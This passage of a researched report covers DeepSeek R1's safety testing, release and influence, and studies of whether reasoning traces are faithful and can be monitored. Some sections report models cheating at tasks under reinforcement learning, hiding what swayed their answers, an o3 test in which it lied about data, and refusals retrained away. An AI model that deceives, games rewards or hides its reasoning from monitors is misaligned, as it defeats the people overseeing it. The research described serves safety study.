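Errors of a few percent hardly affect a comparison between 85.9% and 4.3%, but they could change the ranking of the safest systems, since filtered R1, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are only about two points apart on ordinary questions. DeepSeek also wrote the questions and decided what counted as unsafe, and the test has only 20 questions per subject in each language.

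The more serious limitation is that the category "unsafe" covers both a prejudiced remark and practical help with a crime. The test did not measure whether R1's answers were accurate or would help anyone do something they couldn't otherwise do. The figures are good evidence that the filter matters but weak evidence about how much harm the unfiltered weights could cause.

### What the public could know on release day

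Almost none of this was public on 20 January 2025. The version of the paper released with the weights had no section on safety. It mentioned the reward for harmlessness in the last stage of training and reported only one result related to safety. R1 scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, below V3's 68.0%, because its safety training had led it to refuse some of them. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training.

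DeepSeek published the full safety assessment in September 2025, almost eight months after the weights, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek must have compiled at least part of it after releasing the weights, because it includes some scores taken from a public leaderboard in April 2025 and compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February.

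DeepSeek described its question set as a way to monitor the model's safety, and may well have tested R1 with an earlier form of it before the January release. But people deciding whether to deploy the weights had no results to look at. Peer review seems to have helped, since Scientific American reported that DeepSeek clarified details of the model's safety in response to the referees' comments. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, argued that the risks of such systems are very hard to judge unless developers routinely disclose such details.

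Outside researchers were faster, testing the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on 1,260 prompts within days of R1's release (*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). About 12% of the distilled model's responses were unsafe, ten times the rate for o3-mini, and many of the unsafe responses were worryingly detailed. The distilled model is smaller than the full R1, so these results are weak evidence of how safe the full model is.

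Two further studies soon covered R1 itself. In February, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) described an earlier test in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. It also introduced a set of Chinese questions based on the government's safety standard for generative AI, to fill a gap left by the earlier tests. In March, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to adversarial ones, and that R1 was riskier than V3. Six months later, DeepSeek's own figures supported these conclusions.

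Supporters of open weights can fairly say that publishing them makes this kind of independent testing easier, because nobody needs the developer's permission to examine the model. For R1, however, the testing could only inform people about a model that was already in circulation.

### Who hosted R1 and who changed it

American companies began to offer R1 almost immediately. Microsoft added it to Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI software, on 29 January, around the time Microsoft was raising suspicions that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models. Amazon added R1 to its own cloud a day later. Customers who distrusted a Chinese service could now use the same model without sending their data to DeepSeek.

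People using identical R1 weights could also get quite different safeguards. Microsoft applied its own content filter by default and let customers opt out, while Amazon recommended that customers add its filtering product. Someone who ran R1 on a private server might have no safeguards beyond the model's own training.

Perplexity, an American company that makes an AI search engine, trained R1 further to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and published the new model's weights as R1 1776 on 18 February. For the training, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such subjects and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages. It reported that the new model reasoned as well as the original.

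Many people welcomed R1 1776, but it also illustrates DeepSeek's warning about further training. Less than a month after R1's release, an outside company had removed a set of refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model, apparently without damaging its abilities. Someone with worse intentions could try the same method on the refusals that prevent harm.

R1 also became a standard component for other developers. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that R1 quickly became the most-liked model ever on the company's site. Businesses that had relied on closed models began using R1 directly in their products, and adapting it to a particular field became routine engineering. Hugging Face attributes much of this to the MIT License.

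### OpenAI publishes weights again

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's Sam Altman answered questions on Reddit. According to VICE, one user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that the company was discussing it. He wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it was not the company's highest priority.

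Six months later, on 5 August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models with open weights and a permissive licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. R1 probably influenced the decision, since Altman made his remark in answer to a question about releasing weights, in the week when R1 dominated the news. It is harder to say how much, because OpenAI has never explained what it would have done otherwise.

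OpenAI released gpt-oss more cautiously than DeepSeek had released R1. Altman postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, saying that weights can't be taken back once they are out. OpenAI also trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It concluded that this version stayed below its threshold for high risk, and published the findings alongside the weights. OpenAI was also giving away less, because R1 was DeepSeek's best model, whereas OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and kept its weights private.

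### Chinese companies turn to open releases

The change was larger in China. According to Hugging Face, China's AI industry centred on closed models before R1. Baidu, the search company, went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, each increased their releases eight- to ninefold. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that had mostly kept its models closed, released the open-weight Kimi K2 in July 2025.

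Baidu made the clearest reversal. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for closed models, but on 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, the company announced that it would open its next main model, Ernie 4.5.

R1 was not the only cause. Alibaba had been publishing strong Qwen models well before January 2025, and DeepSeek had already published V3. Hugging Face, whose business benefits from open models, also attributes the shift to the computing shortages, costs and regulations that Chinese companies shared. It also counts each release separately, so a model with many versions can be counted many times. R1's particular contribution was probably to show how much a little-known company could gain from an open release. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received showed Chinese start-ups how open releases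 could help them attract investors and staff. He adds that a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can supply the computers needed to run the model.

The releases continued in 2026, with much larger models. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the full Kimi K3 system in late July. Over the preceding year, it adds, Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other country's. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026) reports that in August Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights a week later. Alibaba had kept its Max models closed throughout 2025.

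Alibaba has since gained more users than DeepSeek's example alone would explain. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang Weilan, 2026) cites Hugging Face figures of more than 3 billion downloads for the Qwen family in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) reports that Chinese companies were still pressing ahead with open source in September, while American AI executives warned that development might need to slow down.

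The Chinese government could stop this. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. He finds it plausible that Beijing would crack down if AI-assisted hacking threatened Chinese interests. A crackdown could keep the next model private, but it could not retract the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

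## What showing the reasoning revealed, and how rivals responded

Most people who tried R1 used DeepSeek's app or website, where they could watch the whole reasoning trace before the answer appeared. OpenAI hid o1's traces. Within five weeks of R1's release, OpenAI and Anthropic were both showing users more of their models' reasoning, though Anthropic has since gone back to summaries.

### What users saw

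The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a training example that shows what the traces look like. The problem depends on the smallest possible value of a sum of square roots. The model first treats the sum as the length of a path made of straight pieces. That idea would solve the problem almost at once, because the shortest path is a straight line, but the model drops it and reaches the same formula through a page of calculus. It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", goes back over its steps and checks the final number. The answer below the trace contains a tidy derivation with no sign of the hesitation.

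Developers using OpenAI's API saw none of o1-preview's reasoning, not even the summary shown to ChatGPT users, as Willison (2024) explained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI still charged them for the hidden reasoning tokens and suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for a suitable prompt. Willison said the policy felt like "a big step backwards". The summaries gave ChatGPT users some useful information, such as, in one crossword example, that the model had detected two clashing answers and was considering a replacement.

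OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that when the company briefed people before releasing o1-preview, watching the full reasoning trace live was usually the "aha" moment that made them see how important the model was, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). DeepSeek had shown such traces on its website since its November preview, and R1 brought them to a much larger audience. If Brown is right, ChatGPT subscribers had used a reasoning model for four months without seeing the most convincing evidence of what it could do, so their exposure to the reasoning itself was less gradual than their exposure to the capability.

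### Why OpenAI hid o1's traces

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it hid the model's reasoning from users. Its main argument was that monitoring a model's reasoning may let a developer spot signs that the model is manipulating a user. For this to work, OpenAI argued, the model must be free to write its reasoning in unaltered form, so the developer cannot train the reasoning to follow company policy or please users. But reasoning without this training may contain things that the company doesn't want its customers to read, so OpenAI decided to leave it unaltered and hide it.

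OpenAI also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage, without elaborating on either. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train models on its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the traces in its answers. It also published a few complete traces as examples.

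The monitoring argument is a stronger reason for leaving traces untrained than for hiding them. A developer could show an untrained trace with a warning, as Anthropic later did. Hiding traces mainly removes the temptation to train them to look better to customers, a temptation that DeepSeek's experience suggests is real.

### How DeepSeek styled the traces

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and DeepSeek changed the style of R1's traces at every stage of training. It said the first change was mainly "product-driven", because users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like someone thinking in the first person.

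For the cold start, people rewrote R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and a language model then produced more examples in the same style. When a trace mixed languages, DeepSeek had V3 translate it into the language of the question. R1 more often writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

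$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

DeepSeek's language reward is the fraction of words in a trace that are in the target language, so a 1,000-word trace with 100 words in the wrong language earns 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the reward for a correct answer. GRPO compares each answer only with the rest of its group, so if every answer in the group is correct, language may be the only thing that separates them. Suppose a group has two correct answers, one with a trace entirely in English and the other with a trace 80% in English. Their rewards are 2.0 and 1.8, the mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. One right answer and one wrong one, both entirely in English, would get the same advantages. Once the model reliably solves a kind of problem, the language reward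 can therefore affect training as strongly as the correctness reward did.

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on its 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. As training went on, the traces mixed languages more and more without the reward but stayed in a consistent language when it was used. The model did about as well in mathematics either way but slightly worse in programming with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the drop for the sake of readability. It did not report the same experiment on the full R1, so the reward's effect on that model's performance is unknown.

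DeepSeek also filtered the reasoning samples it collected in the third stage, removing traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some of the general samples, it had V3 write a trace. DeepSeek instructed the model to begin by working out who the user was and what they needed, and to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone without technical formatting. DeepSeek called the results "artificial reasoning traces". In one published example, the user asks for a short poem. In the trace, the model settles on an undersea treasure hunt and considers two rhyme schemes before it begins the poem.

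In the final stage of training, DeepSeek scored only the final answer for helpfulness, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored both the answer and the trace for harmlessness. It therefore trained its safety policy into the trace, which OpenAI had said a developer must not do if it wants to monitor the model.

DeepSeek added much of the friendly voice, but the habit of rechecking that users saw emerged from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", in R1-Zero's output. They became five to seven times as frequent during training, although nobody had given R1-Zero rewritten examples to copy. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at about that point, which may explain part of the late jump.

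This makes it awkward to treat R1's traces as a record of thought. DeepSeek warned that the first-person style may "elicit unwarranted trust from users" and said the vivid reasoning mostly reflected the company's own engineering. The referee Kambhampati has gone further, arguing against describing such text as thinking at all. For reasoning questions, R1's reward depended on the answer and the language the trace was written in, not on whether the trace's lines were true or the answer followed from them.

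Raw traces can be much harder to read than R1's. In September 2025, researchers published part of the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, from a test in which it decided to lie about scientific data. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the text to notes by someone having a stroke during a meeting. R1's traces are readable partly because of a product decision, so other reasoning models may not produce readable ones.

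### Do the traces mention what changed the answer?

A readable trace can still omit what determined the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the model. They can't observe this directly, so they usually test it with hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the trace includes the hint's influence.

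Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran an early test of this kind on R1. In one version, they told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When R1 switched to that answer, it described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for V3. A trace that merely repeated the professor's opinion did not count.

R1's best result was on the professor cue. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", R1 and every other model almost never acknowledged that this had changed their answer. R1 did better than V3 and the other non-reasoning models on most cues.

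*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, reached a gloomier conclusion. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study used six types of hint on questions from two standard tests, and R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced it 39% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out a hint's influence were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long explanation is not a sign of an honest one. In a separate experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is the most worrying result for monitoring, because this kind of exploitation is what a developer would most want the reasoning to reveal.

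Young then repeated the test on 12 models, with 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. The table collects R1's results.

| Test | What might influence the answer | Traces that acknowledge it, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59 |
| Chua and Evans | A long argument for one option | 34 |
| Chua and Evans | A black square beside one option | 25 |
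| Chua and Evans | An answer inserted as if R1 had given it | 6 |
| Chua and Evans | The user asking "Are you sure?" | Near 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Six types of hint | 39 |
| Young | Five types of written hint | 74.8 |

Young offers three explanations for the jump from 39% to 74.8%: his hints were more explicit, the hosted copy of R1 may have changed, and his judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. The judging method alone can change the result so much that no single percentage can describe how faithful R1 is. A language model judge produced the 74.8% figure, while a second method, which began with a search for key phrases, gave 94.8% on the same responses.

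The comparisons within each study are more useful. Across the 12 models in Young's study, the faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. The models acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints claiming they had chosen that answer before only 35.5% of the time. R1 was one of the easiest models to influence, following the hint in 41.2% of runs.

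Misleading hints may also make R1 look more candid than it usually is. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave R1 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps R1 comments on a bad hint because it conflicts with the model's own working, while a good hint creates no conflict and goes unmentioned. If so, R1 would mention outside influence less often in ordinary use than in tests with misleading hints.

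Even so, someone who reads the trace usually learns more than someone who reads only the answer. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that 95.5% of R1's traces and 72.5% of its answers referred to the hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. OpenAI had hoped to make up for o1's hidden traces by putting the useful ideas in the answer, but at least for hints, that did not happen with gpt-oss.

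Chua and Evans suggest that reasoning models do better than older ones because of how developers train them. Conventional training often uses another network to score the whole response. If that network has no information that the model switched its answer, it may score an honest admission as an error. Chua and Evans had no access to the real scoring networks, so they used GPT-4o as a substitute, and it preferred responses that did not mention the cue. This indirect evidence supports OpenAI's case for leaving the trace alone and counts against DeepSeek's decision to score it for harmlessness.

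### Reading traces to catch misbehaviour

A reasoning trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper OpenAI published in March 2025, reports that the company's models found more complicated ways to cheat at tasks as researchers scaled up reinforcement learning. The only general remedy was for people to watch for cheating by hand. The researchers did not expect this to keep up with more capable models, and saw the reasoning trace as a promising new place to look for cheating.

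In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations recommended monitoring reasoning traces alongside other safety methods. They also warned that the traces might not remain monitorable, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect this.

OpenAI has since become more optimistic. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Its later *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models have trouble controlling what they write in their traces. This is reassuring because it would make it hard for them to hide a plan there.

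The hint studies are consistent with this. A model can be swayed by a professor's opinion without mentioning it in its reasoning, but a complicated task may require it to write out the steps, including the incriminating ones. Monitoring is therefore likely to work best on long, difficult plans and worst on small biases. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's conclusions on its commercial models because they don't have the raw traces, which they do have for R1.

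### How rivals responded

OpenAI made its first change on 6 February 2025, 17 days after R1's release, when it began showing users of its new o3-mini model, including those on the free plan, a longer account of the model's reasoning. iClarified reported that OpenAI said this would give people "more clarity and confidence" in the responses, and noted that the display was now closer to R1's but still a summary. Brown likewise wrote that the new display did not show the raw traces but was "a big step closer".

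OpenAI's statement did not mention R1, but the press made the connection immediately. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) placed the change "in the wake of" DeepSeek's release. TechRadar's writer, who had spent the previous few days criticising o3-mini for showing so little compared with DeepSeek, welcomed the update in *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*. R1 is the most likely cause, because OpenAI had defended its summaries in September and expanded them less than three weeks after a free competitor showed its full reasoning.

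OpenAI still withheld the raw traces. Both TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and ITdaily's *OpenAI shows clearer thought process of its o3-mini model* attribute this to competition.

Anthropic went further on 24 February, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking "visible in raw form". In *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), it said this would help users check answers and help researchers look for deception, and that the traces were often fascinating to read. Whereas DeepSeek had trained R1 to make its reasoning more readable, Anthropic had not trained Claude's usual personality into the traces, and it warned that they might seem impersonal and contain half-baked ideas.

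Anthropic also acknowledged the risks. Its research already suggested that models very often act on factors they don't mention in their reasoning, so it could not use the traces to make strong arguments about safety. Attackers might study the traces to find ways around Claude's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be shown might start to hide some of them. Anthropic called the feature a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show the reasoning of future models.

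Anthropic did reconsider, switching to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. In November 2026 its developer guide, *Thinking*, stated that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary. On newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, developers receive the summary only if they ask for it, though they still pay for all of the reasoning. Several of these models may also refuse requests meant to draw out their reasoning in the answer.

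Google now offers developers "thought summaries", which it synthesises from the raw thoughts of its Gemini models. It used to show full traces in AI Studio, its site for developers, and some users were angry when it removed them. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the model had pointed out flaws in their work in the trace but politely avoided them in the final answer. Without the trace, the user said, they had to guess whether the model had understood them. OpenAI has hardly changed its position since February 2025. According to its developer guide, it still offered summaries and withheld the raw reasoning in the spring of 2026.

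The developers say less about their reasons now than they did in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summaries, a phrase that could refer to attacks on Claude's safeguards, distillation or both. The refusals suggest that distillation is a large part of it, since a company collecting training data would have an obvious use for extracted reasoning. US agencies later accused DeepSeek of distilling models including Claude 3.7, the one whose raw thinking Anthropic had displayed, and newer Claude models that returned only summaries. If the accusation is right, hiding the traces may make distillation less rewarding but doesn't stop it.

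### Researchers and competitors read the same traces

R1's openness helped outside researchers a great deal. Chua and Evans could compare R1 with V3, which has the same base model, and Anthropic's researchers could test R1 alongside Claude. Neither study could have tested o1 the same way, because o1 showed users only a summary of its reasoning, and a summary may leave out a hint that the full trace mentions. Researchers could also run R1 and R1-Zero themselves and compare R1's polished traces with R1-Zero's rougher ones.

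Competitors gained just as much. A smaller model can learn from a trace how to work through a problem, so traces are better training material than answers alone. Other developers soon trained models on R1's traces. DeepSeek's terms allowed this, and the company had more to gain from attention than from keeping its reasoning exclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that cost far more to develop, and each trace they show could help someone build a cheaper substitute.

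A company could give raw traces to approved researchers and summaries to everyone else. That would preserve much of the safety benefit while revealing less, but the company would decide who could check its claims. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer decide this, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read everything it writes. OpenAI accepted this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss with its traces visible, but it continued to hide those of the stronger models it sells.

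## How the free app reached the top of the charts

The DeepSeek app appeared in Apple's US store on 10 January 2025 and reached first place among free apps there 17 days later. DeepSeek was suddenly running a consumer service for millions of people. Within weeks, several governments had restricted the service.

### From launch to first place

DeepSeek added R1 to its app on 20 January. Within a week, *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025), a post by the app-analytics company Appfigures, estimated that people had downloaded the app more than a million times, with about 60% of downloads from Apple's store and the rest from Google Play.

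The United States accounted for only 15% of the iPhone downloads, or roughly 99,000 by Thursday 23 January, compared with China's 35%. On Google Play, Algeria and Egypt each had more downloads than the United States, a result the Appfigures writer found so unusual that they checked the numbers twice.

By Sunday 26 January, the app was second in the US iPhone chart, behind ChatGPT. Google's Gemini was 29th and Microsoft's Copilot 344th, while Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok were outside the top 500. On Monday 27 January, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had reached first place.

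The app soon led the Google Play chart as well, according to Tech.co's *First Apple and Now Google*. By then Appfigures estimated more than 1.2 million downloads from Google Play and nearly 2 million from Apple, about three times its estimate from a few days earlier. Tech.co adds that TechCrunch thought the Apple figure might be closer to five million, because of a label on the app's page. Google Play displays such labels but Apple's store does not, so the five million probably refers to Android downloads.

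### What a chart rank measures

Apple does not publish its chart formula, but the ranking mainly reflects how quickly people are currently downloading an app, not how many have ever installed it or still use it. Reuters called DeepSeek the "top-rated" free app, which is misleading because user ratings are a separate score.

This explains how DeepSeek could pass ChatGPT so quickly. ChatGPT had been in the App Store since May 2023, and many of the Americans who wanted it already had it. DeepSeek had only about 99,000 US iPhone downloads three days before it reached second place. Even if downloads rose sharply that weekend, reaching first place did not mean that more Americans were using DeepSeek than ChatGPT.

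Some people who downloaded the app could not use it. MacStories' *DeepSeek Tops the App Store Charts* reported that logging in was impossible when the article was written. A download counts towards the chart even if the user never manages to log in.

The rank is an even worse measure of how many people used R1. On the day the app reached first place, TechNode noted that its store description still named V3 as the app's model. Pandaily had found the same two weeks earlier. Users got answers from R1 only if they switched on DeepThink mode. Tech.co nevertheless credited R1 with taking the app to the top of both charts.

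Analytics firms estimate installations but cannot see which mode people choose, so the share of users who tried R1 is unknown. The app's chart ranking is good evidence that the public discovered DeepSeek suddenly, but much weaker evidence that people suddenly discovered reasoning models.

### Why it spread

Price is the obvious explanation for the app's popularity. DeepSeek promoted it as free, with no advertisements or in-app purchases, while OpenAI charged at least $20 a month for o1. That difference matters more where $20 is a larger share of people's income, which may help explain the downloads in Algeria and Egypt.

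But price can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT and Gemini also had free versions, though without a reasoning model like o1, and DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview had been free on the web since November without attracting a rush of users. The DeepSeek app had also been free for ten days before R1 arrived.

The app was also unusually good for a free product. It combined R1 with web search and let users watch the model reason, a feature the Appfigures writer specifically mentioned liking. OpenAI's Noam Brown had seen a similar reaction when people first watched o1-preview's full reasoning.

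Press coverage probably accounted for the rest of the app's rise. Estimated downloads roughly tripled over the few days when newspapers were covering DeepSeek's model, its low training cost and its place in the chart. Coverage led people to download the app, the downloads raised its rank, and reporters then wrote about the rank. The download totals don't show how much of the increase came from this loop and how much from the app's own appeal, and many people may have installed it simply out of curiosity.

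### Free reasoning models from American companies

American companies soon offered reasoning models for free too. Microsoft made o1 free to all users of its Copilot assistant in the last days of January, according to Tech Edition. On 31 January, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini and let people on ChatGPT's free plan use it by selecting "Reason" when they wrote a message. o3-mini was the first reasoning model available to ChatGPT's free users, 141 days after paying subscribers got o1-preview and 11 days after R1.

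OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at its medium setting, matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science. ChatGPT's free users therefore got something close to R1's main strengths without installing a Chinese app. Their use was limited, while subscribers to the $20 plan could send 150 messages a day.

OpenAI had already previewed o3-mini in December 2024, before R1's release, but R1 may have affected when o3-mini came out. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI brought the release forward in response to R1. If so, DeepSeek's release also exposed people who never used its app to new AI capabilities sooner.

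### Outages and an exposed database

On 27 January, the day its app reached first place, DeepSeek limited new registrations, saying its services were under large-scale malicious attack. MacStories blamed the app's popularity for login problems. Both explanations may be right, since a flood of malicious requests and a rush of real users can overload a service in much the same way. The limits were still in place three days later, when Italy's data protection authority examined the website.

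Researchers at the security company Wiz tested DeepSeek's defences because of the attention it was getting. Within minutes they found a more serious problem, a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

The researchers had started by listing about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. Two accepted connections on unusual ports (the numbered channels a server uses for different kinds of traffic). These led to a ClickHouse database, a type companies often use to store logs. The researchers could send it commands from an ordinary web browser and get back a list of its tables.

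One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, four days before the app appeared in Apple's store. The entries included users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's API. A server may write many entries for a single request, so the table may have covered fewer than a million conversations or users. An intruder would also have had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz did not test this because it only listed what was there.

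Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database promptly. The flaw was unrelated to how R1 works and did not affect people running downloaded copies of the model on their own computers. But it gave users of the app a good reason to distrust DeepSeek with their conversations, whatever they thought of the Chinese government.

### Italy and South Korea act over personal data

Italy was the first country to act against the service. After a complaint from the consumer organisation Altroconsumo, the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected, why, and where it stored them. DeepSeek had 20 days to reply but did so within two. Fortune (2025) dates Italy's block to 28 January, but the authority only sent its questions that day.

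Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, announced the block on 30 January in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). It ordered the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, a reply it called "entirely unsatisfactory".

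*The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, by the lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio, sets out the legal grounds. DeepSeek said it had removed the app from the stores, but Italians could still reach the website, so the authority concluded that DeepSeek was offering them a service and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applied. Article 27 requires a foreign company in this position to appoint a representative in the EU. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored the data in China, and the authority also held that this violated the law's safeguards, particularly the security requirements of Article 32.

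Article 58(2)(f) gave the power to impose the limit, according to datenschutz notizen, a data-protection site. The order has no fixed end date. D'Ottavio writes that it applies until the investigation has clarified the problems and DeepSeek has fixed them. The block was incomplete, since Italians who already had the app reported that it still worked.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced an investigation of DeepSeek on 7 February. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the commission published its findings on 24 April. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent, and had not mentioned this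 in its privacy policy.

The data sent to one of the Chinese companies, the ByteDance affiliate Volcano, included what users had typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The commission considered the transfer of users' prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek had stopped it on 10 April.

The commission estimated that the transfers may have affected around 1.5 million users. The app had about 50,000 daily users in South Korea over roughly 30 days, which multiplies to 1.5 million. If the commission calculated its figure this way, it counted each person once for every day they used the app, and the number of people affected was much smaller.

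Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse to have their data sent abroad or used in training, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission had also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent to Volcano, but an official said the commission could not yet confirm the deletion. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

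### Bans on official devices

Most governments left the public free to use the app and restricted only their own staff. The table shows some of the main bans.

| Government | Date | What the ban covers | Stated concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | State government devices | Data collection and Chinese infiltration of critical infrastructure |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies, critical infrastructure | Leaks and the transfer of information across borders |
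| Australia | 4 February 2025 | All federal government systems and devices | Data collection and exposure of the data to directions from outside the courts |
| United States | Public notice on 19 October 2026 | Civilian federal agencies, including services from other companies that use DeepSeek's models | Transfer of sensitive data to China, malware and other security flaws |

Texas governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek along with several other Chinese apps (OECD, *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns*, 2025). New York, Tennessee and Virginia followed with bans. Fortune reported in early February that NASA and the US Navy had already blocked their staff from using the chatbot. South Korea blocked it on government devices at about the same time.

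Marketing-Interactive reports that Taiwan's digital ministry cited principles from 2019, which predate DeepSeek and forbid government agencies to use technology that could endanger national security. Chin reports in *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says* that the ministry objected to DeepSeek because it was a Chinese product whose operation sent data abroad.

Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, banned DeepSeek from government devices on the advice of the intelligence agencies. She found that it posed an "unacceptable level of security risk", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. She issued the ban under the government's Protective Security Policy Framework, which was also the basis for a 2023 direction restricting TikTok on official devices. The Australian Department of Home Affairs'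 *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* still lists the DeepSeek ban alongside directions from 2026, and Global Trade Alert's *Australia* gives no revocation date for it.

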